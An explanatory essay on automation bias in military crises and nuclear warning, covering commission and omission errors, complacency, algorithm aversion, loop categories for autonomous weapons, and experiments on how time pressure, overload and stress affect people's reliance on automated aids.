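# Automation bias in military crises, nuclear warning and pre-delegated responses

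## What automation bias is and where armed forces rely on machines

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants, instead of checking its output. It occurs wherever people supervise machines that usually work, from cockpits to accounts offices. Armed forces have particular reason to worry about it because they use computers to pick out targets, detect attacks and, in some cases, return fire.

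Suppose an officer is on duty at a missile-warning centre. A computer that combines signals from satellites and radars shows missiles heading for the officer's country, and the officer has eight minutes to tell superiors whether the attack is real. The officer could check the raw radar picture on a second screen or telephone another warning station. But checking takes time, and the computer has been right on every shift the officer can remember.

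### The basic terms

A commission error is acting on wrong advice from a machine. An officer makes one by reporting an attack when the computer wrongly indicates one, either without looking at the second screen or after looking and finding the radar picture empty. Such errors can happen without artificial intelligence. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) gives the example of the British Post Office scandal, in which people who trusted a faulty accounting system believed that hundreds of sub-postmasters were thieves, and 736 were wrongfully prosecuted.

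An omission error is a failure to notice or act because the machine raised no alert. In the officer's case, missiles are on the way and their tracks are visible on the radar, but the officer does nothing because no alarm has sounded.

In *Automation*, a report on research carried out with NASA, Skitka measured both errors in one experiment. Eighty students performed a simulated flying task with gauges to watch and a map to follow. Half of them had a computerised aid that prompted them when they needed to respond. The experimenters told these students that the aid was fallible and that the gauges were always accurate. The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions, the aid gave a wrong instruction that contradicted the other instruments. Students followed the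 wrong instruction an average of 3.92 times, and only one student never did.

The students with the aid still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for those without it, so the aid prevented more errors than it caused. They estimated its reliability at about 81 percent when it was 94 percent, yet still followed it when it contradicted gauges they knew to be right. Overestimating the aid's reliability therefore does not explain their behavior. The participants were undergraduates meeting a course requirement, so these figures should not be taken as error rates for trained officers.

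Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of a machine that has usually worked well. For example, an officer who used to compare the computer's output with the radar picture every ten minutes now does it once a shift. The computer has made no errors so far, and on most nights it will make none. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See mention the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not step in when its automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. A review of the experimental literature, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping effects in which attention plays the central part. Complacency describes how closely the officer watches the machine, while automation bias also covers what the officer then decides.

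People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, of rejecting machine advice that is better than their own judgement. Suppose a computer is better than an officer at telling missiles from satellite launches, but it raised one false alarm last month. Tonight it correctly classifies a rocket as a satellite launch, but the officer no longer trusts it and reports an attack. The result is a false warning, as in the commission error above. Distrust is therefore dangerous too, because, like over-trust, it can cause either a false warning or a missed attack.

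The term "algorithm aversion" comes from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015). In the first of their five studies, 361 people acted as admissions officers and predicted how well business students would do. Some first saw 15 forecasts by a statistical model along with the true results, some saw the results of their own forecasts, some saw both and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus, which was a dollar for each of ten forecasts that came close enough. The model forecast better than people did in all five studies. Yet people who had seen the model perform, and therefore err, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it beat the human. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute this to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake.

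Aversion gets less official attention than over-trust. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, point out that the 2023 Political Declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries have endorsed, calls for training personnel to reduce automation bias. They argue that aversion can do just as much harm. They add that although nobody can over-trust a machine and be averse to it at the same moment, a person without automation bias is not necessarily averse and may be using the machine well.

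Calibrated trust here means reliance that matches how accurate the system is in the situation at hand. Lee and See distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour, and Skitka's students show why the distinction is useful. Lee and See also describe a fault called poor resolution, in which large changes in what a machine can do produce only small changes in how far people trust it. An example would be an officer who went on believing the warning computer almost as before, after a software update had made it much worse at recognising satellite launches.

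The words "in the situation at hand" matter for warnings of rare events because the right amount of reliance on an alarm depends on how likely an attack already was. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the computer raises an alarm in 99 of 100 real attacks and a false alarm on one quiet night in 1,000. In peacetime the officer might put the chance of an attack on any given night at one in a million. An alarm lifts that chance to about one in 1,000, so the alarm is almost certainly false. If a crisis has already raised the starting chance to one in 100, the same machine's alarm lifts it to about 91 percent. The starting chance is itself a human guess, which frightened people may get badly wrong.

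### Human in, on and out of the loop

Armed forces sort automated weapons by what a person still has to do. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. The interceptor missiles at the officer's base, for example, launch only when the officer presses a key. With a human on the loop, the interceptors would launch by themselves and the officer could only interrupt them. With a human out of the loop, the officer would have no role once the system was switched on.

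American policy uses similar categories, set out in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 and summarized in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The Pentagon's definition of "in the loop" is looser than the everyday one, because it covers weapons that engage individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, including missiles that guide themselves after launch. One approval can therefore cover several strikes. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a commander who sends a drone swarm against a formation of tanks that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. It is unclear whether the original approval allows the swarm to hunt for them one by one.

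American policy does not require a human in the loop, according to Horowitz (2025) in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, though many people believe it does. The Department of Defense requires that weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. The US government has described "appropriate" as a flexible term, and the Congressional Research Service says the phrase refers to broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, rather than manual control of it. The Senate Armed Services Committee included the phrase in its draft defence bill for fiscal year 2027, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* noted that the bill did not specify what that judgement would look like.

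The category also depends on how commanders choose to use a weapon. Anduril, an American arms company, markets its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, and the drone can carry out a whole mission by itself. Just Security reports that in the field, the operator has still made the final decision on each target. Commanders could change that with an order, without modifying the drone.

None of these labels measures how much thinking the person does. The officer with a key to press formally makes the decision, but the computer has already chosen which signals to display, classified them and used up part of the eight minutes. If the officer has no time to look at the second screen, or has standing instructions to follow the computer unless something is plainly wrong, pressing the key adds very little beyond formal approval. A supervisor on the loop with an independent radar and half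 an hour to spare may contribute far more. An organisation can formally adopt human-machine teaming, meaning the division of one task between people and machines so that each contributes to the result, without the person at the console contributing much in practice.

Some scholars warn that decision-support systems will turn operators from active decision-makers into passive recipients of a machine's output. Kahn and colleagues (2026) attribute the failing to humans rather than to the systems, except where people have written procedures that tell operators to carry out recommendations without critical thought. That exception may be large, because an organisation that buys software to go faster has a motive to write such procedures or to set a pace that has the same effect.

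### Three places where the problem arises

Armed forces use automation most widely in targeting and intelligence, where decision-support systems sort information or recommend actions to a person who decides. The United States has the Maven Smart System, which uses computer vision and other machine learning to help identify targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, US commanders in the war against Iran reportedly received information in minutes that used to take hours or days. Ukraine combines battlefield data with systems called Delta, GisArta and Kropyva. Israel's use of Gospel and Lavender to generate targeting recommendations in Gaza has been very controversial. Kahn and colleagues now think early reports that operators approved Lavender's suggestions within seconds were probably wrong. They put more weight on the level of confidence that Israeli commanders were willing to accept.

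According to the same paper, 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps using Maven performed about as well as a targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war that needed more than 2,000 support staff. Some of the work that people no longer do was presumably checking, though the headcount doesn't show how many of the support staff ever caught a colleague's mistake.

Software that recommends targets but does not fire weapons appears to fall outside Directive 3000.09, which does not cover autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole chain of software, from sensor to strike, as a weapon system. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days.

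Nuclear attack warning, where the imaginary officer works, is part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people and systems that detect attacks, inform leaders and carry launch orders. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, according to Shanahan's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025). The time pressure comes largely from an option called launch under attack, which means launching nuclear weapons after warning of an incoming strike but before it destroys them. A government that wants to keep this option has only the missiles' flight time to detect them, confirm the warning, decide and send the order. Waiting for the strike to land removes the risk of acting on a false alarm, but the government may lose its weapons.

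Shanahan, a retired American lieutenant general, saw no evidence in 2025 that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command, control and communications systems or formal decision procedures. He thought AI would almost certainly influence decisions indirectly, through intelligence and surveillance systems that inform the same leaders, who might not know that AI had shaped what they were reading. He thought AI could also improve early warning and track an adversary's forces more consistently, but he expected the risks of faster decisions and less human involvement to outweigh these benefits. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising a nuclear launch. The agreement is non-binding and does not limit how much of the evidence behind that judgement may come from a machine.

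The remaining area is pre-delegated defence and retaliation. Pre-delegation means giving subordinates or machines authority in advance to use force under stated conditions. A captain may switch on a gun that fires at incoming missiles automatically, because no crew could react fast enough. A government may authorise certain commanders to retaliate if an attack kills its leaders. In both cases, someone uses judgement beforehand to set the conditions, and the only task left during the crisis is to establish whether they have been met. If a sensor is used for that task and nobody checks it, automation bias has moved to an earlier stage, where it may be harder to see.

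This raises three questions. When do people over-trust machines, given that they often distrust them too? How does over-trust affect decisions in a crisis, when people have only minutes and little evidence? And what is lost when a machine replaces colleagues who checked one another? When the officer phones the other warning station, the call provides an independent check only if the person who answers has not been looking at the same computer's output.

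## Why people stop checking reliable machines

An officer at a warning centre who stops comparing the raw radar picture with the computer's output probably does so without ever deciding to. The comparison has never turned up a mistake, and the officer also has logs to fill in and calls to answer. Superiors notice when those duties slip, but nobody notices a skipped comparison because nothing comes of it. After a year, the officer reads the computer's summary and feels informed about the sky, although the summary shows only what the computer has concluded. If the computer then misreads a signal, the officer misses the error because they no longer check the radar picture that would reveal it.

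Psychologists think people stop checking reliable machines partly because of how attention works and partly because of trust. Both explanations came from research on cockpits and control rooms, long before language models. They have held up fairly well, though neither explains everything that later experiments found.

### How attention moves elsewhere

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, starts from the fact that people cannot watch everything. Complacency appears mainly when a manual task competes with monitoring the machine. People attend to the manual task because it suffers as soon as they neglect it, while the machine keeps working. Since the machine is nearly always right, neglecting it rarely does harm, and people learn that neglect is safe. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, calls this "learned carelessness". Noticing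 a failure can reverse the lesson, but people who have stopped checking notice fewer failures.

The classic experiment is by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993). Volunteers who were not pilots flew a simulator, doing some tasks by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and sometimes missed a fault. The system's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and alternated between high and low for others. After about 20 minutes, those with the constant system were much worse at spotting the faults it missed. When the volunteers only had to watch the gauges, they spotted the failures efficiently, and the pattern of reliability made no difference. So they were able to monitor the system, but they did it poorly when they had other tasks and its reliability stayed constant.

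Knowing about automation bias does not necessarily prevent it. In a 2024 study, Kahn and colleagues quote an email from Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, who tried its Autopilot driving system in the weeks before the first fatal American accident involving it. He wrote that he had become so comfortable with Autopilot that he drove past his exits while absorbed in emails and calls. He added that he knew this was not a recommended use.

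### How trust takes the place of looking

Attention explains why the officer looks away but not why the officer feels entitled to, which Lee and See's account of trust helps explain. In their account, beliefs about a machine produce trust, trust produces an intention to rely on it, and that intention usually leads to reliance. It may not if, for example, an operator trusts a system but has no time to switch it on. Lee and See also describe trust as a substitute for supervision when people cannot directly observe or fully understand what they depend on. This use of trust is sensible, and a modern organisation could hardly work without it.

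Lee and See distinguish three things that trust in a machine can rest on: its performance (what it has done so far), its process (how it works) and its purpose (what its designers built it for). After a year of quiet shifts, an officer knows a lot about the warning computer's performance and perhaps very little about its process. Hundreds of quiet nights are good evidence that the computer seldom raises false alarms, but they are no evidence of how it would classify a real salvo of missiles. The officer may well trust it to classify a real salvo correctly because it has raised so few false alarms.

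Lee and See use "specificity" to mean the degree to which a person's trust is tied to a particular function or component rather than to the system as a whole. The warning computer combines data from satellites and radars into a single picture. If one satellite starts sending bad data, an officer with specific trust will doubt the parts of the picture that depend on it, while an officer who trusts the system as a whole will keep believing all of it.

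People also transfer trust from one machine to another. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) cites a finding by Duan and colleagues that users carry the trust they learned with one AI system over to the next, but seldom assume that one colleague is reliable because another was. Kahn and colleagues mention a study with a similar result, in which drivers who had first used a more capable automated system took it as their baseline for trusting others that might be less capable. If a warning centre replaces its computer, operators may trust the new one from the start because they trusted the old one.

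Trust only partly explains why people rely on machines, however. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which radiologists rated advice lower in quality when they believed it came from AI, but still relied on it. In another study they reviewed, trust accounted for at most 24.1 percent of the variation in how much people relied on the machine. Asking officers whether they trust the computer would therefore be a poor way to find out whether they check it.

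### What the flight experiment measured

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick examined both accounts with a single task, which they gave to 80 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a moving circle lined up with a symbol for the aircraft. This work was continuous and took the most attention. The student also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone, where it stayed for ten seconds, or the aircraft passed a marker on the map. There were eight flights of a little over eight minutes each. A computerised aid that announced these events was welcome.

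French and Lindsay (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making*, cite published results in which people using an automated aid detected 59 percent of the events it failed to announce, while people without the aid detected 97 percent. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) said this gap should cause alarm about cockpit design. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, of which students followed about two-thirds on average, and just under a quarter of the students followed all six.

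The results are more mixed when split by whether the aid was right. On the 88 events where it was right, students with the aid responded correctly about 83 times, compared with about 72 for students without it. On the 12 events where it was wrong or silent, the figures were about 5.6 and 11.8. The aid therefore added about eleven correct responses and lost about six. Per event, its failures lost about four times as many correct responses as its correct prompts added. If the students had behaved the same way however often the aid failed, its advantage would have disappeared once it failed on about a fifth of the events. They would probably have changed their behaviour before that, but the ratio shows why a modest number of machine errors can cancel much of the benefit.

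According to the attention account, the aid let students shift their attention from the gauges to the joystick. That should have improved their steering, but it did not improve significantly. They also rated the session just as difficult as the other students did. Perhaps they stopped scanning the gauges but did not use the spare attention for anything else. The questionnaires suggest an explanation based on responsibility instead. Students who said that the aid had let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds, with correlations of 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions. However, they answered after the flights, so having just relied on the aid may have led them to describe it that way.

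The experiment also doesn't show whether students who made commission errors failed to look at the gauge, or looked and followed the aid anyway. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* calls the first weak automation bias and the second strong automation bias, and links the first to complacency and negligence. An earlier simulator study from 1992, which French and Lindsay describe, gives some evidence for the weak kind. An electronic checklist suggested that flight crews shut down engine number one because of fire damage, while the ordinary instruments showed that engine number two was in worse condition. Three-quarters of the crews with the electronic checklist shut down number one, compared with a quarter of those with a paper checklist. Recordings showed that crews with the electronic checklist discussed much less information before they acted. The study was small, but it suggests that the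 checklist's advice led crews to stop looking for information early.

Stein describes pilots who had said they would not shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, but then did so in the simulator. People's predictions of how they will respond to a machine are weak evidence of their actual behavior.

### When checking is the hard part

All of these tasks had easy checks, such as glancing at a gauge to see whether it is in the red. In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed the literature and found the bias even when people had only one task, typically where they had to diagnose something rather than monitor it and where the aid's answer was hard to verify. This suggests that competition for attention is not the whole explanation.

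To check a computer's reading of a heart trace, a doctor has to read the trace, which is the job the computer was there to do. When checking takes as long as doing the work unaided, the aid saves time only for people who skip the check. An organisation that buys such an aid to save time is in effect relying on some people to skip it.

Lyell and Coiera suggest that the common factor is cognitive load, the amount of mental work a decision demands. They also warn that few studies had compared errors with those of an unaided control group and reported whether the difference was statistically significant. A later experiment, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, complicates their suggestion. Participants missed prescribing errors that the software did not flag and acted on clinically wrong alerts, but harder tasks and interruptions did not affect either kind of mistake. When the software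 flagged errors correctly, participants made far fewer of them.

Not checking can be sensible. Suppose a machine makes one mistake in 1,000 outputs, and a check takes a minute and catches half of the mistakes. Someone who checks everything spends about 33 hours for each mistake caught. That time is well spent if the mistake would start a war, but not if it would send a crate to the wrong depot. Many experiments show that people missed errors, but not that they checked too little given the machine's accuracy and the stakes. Skitka's experiment is better than most in this respect because her students could check at a glance.

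### What newer studies add

Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 experimental studies from 2015 to April 2025, with a total of 19,774 participants. They conclude that automation bias depends on professional expertise, knowledge of AI, the effort of checking and the complexity of a system's explanations, as well as on over-trust and limited attention.

Expertise helps people resist a machine's errors, but less than one might hope. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. These drops partly reflect the loss of good advice, so they overstate the harm compared with having no machine. But the very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when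 the suggestions were wrong, so they were not working independently of them.

More experienced radiologists were less likely to accept a wrong suggestion of higher risk, but all the groups made similar numbers of omission errors. Matzen and colleagues found that people had more trouble spotting targets the AI had missed than spotting its false alarms. An alarm gives people a particular place to look and a claim to check, but to catch a missed target they have to search everything the machine didn't flag, without any prompt to do so.

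Several studies in the review found no automation bias. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc gave people algorithmic scores for decisions about teachers' contracts. Participants followed the scores selectively, and were more willing to end the contracts of low-scoring teachers with Moroccan-sounding names than those of similarly scored teachers with Dutch names. Two other studies also found that people mainly accepted advice that confirmed their existing views. This failure differs from the officer's drift and may be worse in a tense situation. An officer who already expects an attack might accept an alarm without checking it but check an all-clear repeatedly.

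### Better machines, harder errors

People tend to catch a smaller share of a machine's errors when the machine is more reliable. In an invented example, two aids each produce 10,000 outputs. The first makes 100 errors, and its user, who has seldom seen it fail, catches 20 of them. The second makes 1,000 errors, and its wary user catches 700.

| | Aid wrong 1% of the time | Aid wrong 10% of the time |
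|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 100 | 1,000 |
| Errors the user catches | 20 | 700 |
| Errors that get through | 80 (0.8% of outputs) | 300 (3% of outputs) |
| Chance that a given error gets through | 80% | 30% |

The more reliable aid is the better choice overall, even though the less reliable one keeps its user more alert. Even if the user of the more reliable aid caught no errors, only 1 percent of outputs would be wrong, against 3 percent with the less reliable aid. To match the more reliable aid's final error rate of 0.8 percent, the user of the less reliable one would have to catch 92 percent of its errors.

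But each error the better aid makes is much more likely to go unnoticed. People mostly learn about the errors they catch. The user of the better aid catches 20 in 10,000 and could reasonably conclude that it is wrong 0.2 percent of the time, when the true figure is five times as high. The user of the worse aid catches 700 and would estimate 7 percent instead of 10. So the user who checks least also underestimates the error rate by a larger factor, and sees even less reason to check. This is only a tendency, since the students in Skitka's study underestimated their aid's reliability and followed it anyway.

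Whether the better aid is also safer depends on how much damage its remaining errors do. In the example, it loses its advantage if each uncaught error does 3.75 times as much damage as an uncaught error of the worse aid. That could easily happen, because engineers tend to fix the common faults first. The faults that remain occur in unusual conditions, when a mistake may do the most damage. The error rate can also vary with conditions. A warning computer that is wrong 1 percent of the time on average might almost never be wrong in ordinary conditions, where its operators form their habits, but be wrong half the time when an adversary is feeding it false signals.

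Stein, who writes about regulators using AI to review the safety of nuclear power plants, argues that the key question is whether anyone will catch the AI's errors. He cites a large randomised study with written cases, in which an accurate AI model raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while a systematically biased one lowered it by 11.3 points. Stein also argues that the problem remains when work is slow, because reviewers who have months to decide face less pressure but have more time to get used to a tool that is usually right.

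### Fluent text and hidden sources

A student who doubts an automated prompt about a gauge can look at the gauge itself, but a language model's answer usually combines the conclusion with a description of the evidence. Suppose an intelligence officer receives a machine-written paragraph concluding that activity at a foreign air base is consistent with an exercise. The same system produced the conclusion, the reasons for it and the description of the evidence. To check the paragraph, the officer needs to know which reports and images the system used, how old they were and whether they support each sentence. If the paragraph does not identify them, the officer can judge only whether it sounds right.

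Gaps and hesitations often reveal that a person doesn't understand what they are writing about, but a language model's false sentences generally read as smoothly as the true ones around them. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, calls these inventions confabulations and warns that people easily overlook them because they tend to defer to automated aids. Omissions are even harder to catch, because a reader can check a sentence against its source but can find out what a summary left out only by reading the full documents, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary.

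Asking the model whether it is sure does not help much, because the same model produces both answers. Explanations do not reliably help either. In the study of written cases that Stein describes, the biased AI model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Romeo and Conti's review similarly found that explanations often made people more willing to accept a system without making their decisions more accurate. Very technical explanations added to the mental work, and in one study very simple ones made people the most vulnerable to wrong advice. Explanations also give people more to check, and people may take an explanation as a sign that someone has already checked.

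Experiments with language models fit this pattern, though they also show real benefits. In a randomised trial that Stein cites, help from GPT-4 raised accuracy in assessing patients with chest pain from 47 to 65 percent for one group of patients and from 63 to 80 percent for another. But *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes another randomised study, in which physicians using an advanced language model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses when the model was wrong.

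*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* summarises a study by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked on difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. With the AI, they felt more confident and found the work easier, even in cases where they dropped a correct answer for a wrong one. Their confidence rose without justification in about a third of cases. This makes it risky to rely on people to check when they feel unsure, because the conversation that introduced the error also removed their doubt.

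### Whether a person plus a machine beats either alone

In Skitka's study, students using an automated aid did barely better than the aid could have done alone. The aid was right on 88 of 100 events, so a student who followed its every recommendation and otherwise did nothing would have scored 88. The students scored 88.67, even though they had accurate gauges in front of them the whole time. This result is discouraging for the usual argument for keeping a person at the console, which is that people and machines make different mistakes and so should do better together than either would alone.

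*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people without it, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. The losses came in tasks where people made decisions, and results were better when they created something, such as a text. The combination tended to beat both the person and the AI when the person was better to begin with, but adding the person tended to make the result worse when the AI was better.

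Overriding a reliable machine can lower accuracy, which gives people a reason to stop checking it. Suppose a machine answers a yes-or-no question correctly 90 percent of the time and a person 80 percent, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 100 cases, both are right in 72, both are wrong in 2, only the machine is right in 18, and only the person is right in 8. Someone who always follows the machine gets 90 right. To do better, the person has to override it in more of the 8 cases than of the 18, without knowing which are which. A person who overrides it in half of all disagreements corrects 4 of its mistakes on average but rejects 9 of its correct answers, leaving 85 right.

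If the machine improves to 99 percent accuracy, then in 1,000 cases only the person is right in 8, and only the machine is right in 198. A person who wrongly overrides the machine in just 5 percent of those 198 cases loses about ten correct answers, more than the eight they could gain by overriding it correctly. As the machine improves, people must judge more precisely when to distrust it, but they get less practice at doing so.

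Most of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled predate today's language models, and the later medical results do not settle whether the findings still hold. The trial with GPT-4 and the study with written cases both compared clinicians using the machine with clinicians working unaided, and found that the machine helped. To show that clinicians also improve on the machine's own performance, a study has to report how the machine did alone on the same cases.

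An average over test cases also cannot settle whether to keep the officer. The arithmetic assumes the machine is right 99 percent of the time, but nobody knows whether that is true for an attack that has never happened. An officer who slightly lowers accuracy on ordinary nights might be worth keeping for the one night when the machine fails in a way its designers did not foresee. That argument depends on the officer having some evidence that did not come through the computer and still being in the habit of looking at it.

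## How time pressure, stress and fear of blame change reliance

When an alarm sounds during a crisis, the officer at the warning centre may have eight minutes to report while four conversations are going on. The officer may have been told that morning that war was likely, and may believe that superiors would forgive a false warning sooner than a missed attack. A short deadline, overload, an expectation of attack and unequal blame tend to occur together, but they affect how people check a warning in different ways. Most of the experimental evidence concerns deadlines.

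### Short deadlines

Mary Cummings, an engineer who studies how people supervise automated weapons and vehicles, examined the time-critical job of redirecting cruise missiles in flight. The US Navy was developing the Tactical Tomahawk, which a controller could send to a new target after launch. Cummings trained 64 engineering students for about an hour and a half, then gave them a printed table of the missiles that could reach a newly found target and the time left to redirect each one. Every student chose a missile twice, once from the table alone and once with symbols showing how a computer ranked the three best options. For half of the students, the computer's ranking was wrong because its algorithm could not take into account a piece of intelligence they had.

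The students chose faster with the ranking but were no more accurate overall. When the computer was wrong, they made more mistakes than when it was right but took no longer to choose, so the conflicting intelligence does not seem to have made them pause. Cummings responded by having the computer find the usable missiles without recommending one, leaving the choice to the controller. The experiment did not vary the deadline, so it cannot show whether hurrying the students would have made them rely on the computer more.

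Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) varied time pressure in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. Participants worked through logic puzzles, using a list of rules to choose medicines for sick aliens. An AI recommended the best medicine 60 percent of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20 percent of the time and a wrong one the rest of the time. Over-reliance meant giving the AI's answer when it was not the best. Under time pressure, a clock counted down 60 seconds for each alien and then turned red, though participants could keep working after that.

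In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without the clock. When the advice appeared together with the puzzle, over-reliance was 51 percent without the clock and 56 percent with it, not a significant difference. People who had worked against the clock kept up their hurried pace after it disappeared, which made the two conditions harder to compare. So in the second experiment, 316 people each worked for 20 minutes, either entirely with the clock or entirely without it.

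| Second experiment | Score without clock | Score with clock | Over-reliance without clock | Over-reliance with clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 66% | 51% | – | – |
| Advice shown with the puzzle | 77% | 74% | 41% | 59% |
| Advice shown after a first answer | 79% | 76% | 36% | 44% |

In this case, time pressure significantly increased over-reliance when people saw the advice along with the puzzle. The increase was smaller when they had to commit to an answer first. But the results are much less alarming than the over-reliance figures, since time pressure lowered scores by only about three points for people with advice, compared with 15 points for people without it. Hurried people who saw the advice at once still scored slightly above the 70 percent the AI would have scored alone, and far above hurried people without advice.

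In other experiments, pressure has not clearly increased over-reliance. Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, gave people either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-ray images of luggage. When the aid gave its advice before the inspection, the shorter time hurt performance both with and without the aid. When the advice came afterwards, the shorter time hurt only the people working without it. People using the aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone, so many would have done better by following it more.

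In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested 28 pathology staff, more than half with over 15 years' experience. The staff estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Half the images came with a ten-second countdown. Rosbach and colleagues counted automation bias when someone's first estimate was on the right side of a 25 percent threshold and their second was on the wrong side, like the AI's. This happened in 19 of 280 estimates without the countdown and 19 of 280 with it, about 7 percent in each case. Some of these people might have changed their estimates after two weeks anyway.

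The countdown did seem to make the errors larger. In the 19 hurried cases, the final estimates missed the true figure by an average of 28 percentage points, compared with 19 points in the unhurried cases. Across all the estimates, the weight people gave to the AI rose from 0.41 to 0.48 under the countdown, while the weight on their own earlier estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. They may not have noticed that they were relying more on the AI. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), a related analysis of pathology estimates, reliance also rose under time pressure, but average confidence barely changed, from 3.65 to 3.63 on a five-point scale.

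### Why haste can work in either direction

An officer can read the word "attack" on a computer display in a second, but checking it against the raw radar picture takes minutes. If the deadline is too short for that check, the officer has only the computer's label to go on. But if the computer produces a two-page assessment and the officer has already formed a view from the radar, a hurried officer may leave the assessment unread and keep that view, even if the computer is right.

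*How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023) separated the time for studying a problem from the time for making a final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. People followed the AI more when they had longer for the final decision. Less time to study the problem beforehand had no consistent effect. Reconsidering an answer takes time, and people without it tend to keep the answer they have, so it matters whether they see the AI's suggestion before or after forming their own answer.

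Relying more on an aid can also improve performance. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes a 2009 finding by Rice and Keller that people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and performed worse than the aid would have alone. People under time pressure followed it and did as well as the aid or better. In a simulated drone search for targets, time pressure again made people depend more on an aid, which helped when the aid was reliable and hurt when it was not. An officer under pressure seldom knows whether the aid is reliable at that moment, especially if an adversary is trying to deceive it.

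More time does not guarantee more checking. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people to read a set of conflicting documents and write a reasoned decision in either 10 or 30 minutes. People who had a language model from the start wrote better essays than those who began alone when they had 10 minutes, but worse ones when they had 30. The extra 20 minutes barely helped people who had the model from the start, and their ratings of their own critical thinking barely reflected the difference. These results are essay scores, not measurements of reliance, but they suggest that a longer warning time would help an officer less if their first view of the situation was a machine's summary.

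### Overload

An officer can be overloaded without being short of time, for instance with an hour to spare and 400 reports to read. Cummings considered a launch of 128 Tomahawk missiles and concluded that searching through them by hand would overwhelm a controller. At that scale, the controller realistically has to rely on the machine. The controller can still check a few of its outputs, but usually only those the machine has selected for display.

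Cummings also found signs of automation bias in a simulation where one person supervised several drones and software went ahead unless that person objected. In such an arrangement, the software's plan goes ahead if the supervisor is too distracted to object. Overload can also spoil the checks that people do make. For example, someone may look up the wrong radar track and be falsely reassured. In US Navy tests, experienced teams sometimes lost awareness of the situation, and people confused tracks with similar numbers, such as 7003 and 7033.

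The effect on reliance is less certain than the effect on performance. Extra work made no difference to errors in the electronic prescribing experiment, perhaps because the participants were already checking so little that the extra work could not reduce their checking further.

### Expecting an attack

An officer's expectation of attack is partly legitimate grounds for believing an alarm, but fear can inflate it. The 91 percent chance of attack in the earlier example assumed a starting chance of one in 100. If a frightened officer assumed that figure when the evidence supported only one in 10,000, the true chance after the alarm would be about 9 percent. The computer is equally accurate in both cases, so an officer who trusted the computer the right amount could still badly overestimate the chance of attack.

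The expectation also makes a second look seem unnecessary, even though it can greatly change the estimated chance of attack. Suppose an independent radar would show nothing in 5 percent of real attacks and in 99 percent of false alarms. If the officer checks the radar and it shows nothing, a 91 percent chance of attack falls to about 34 percent. That is still terrifying, but it might persuade a government to wait for more evidence.

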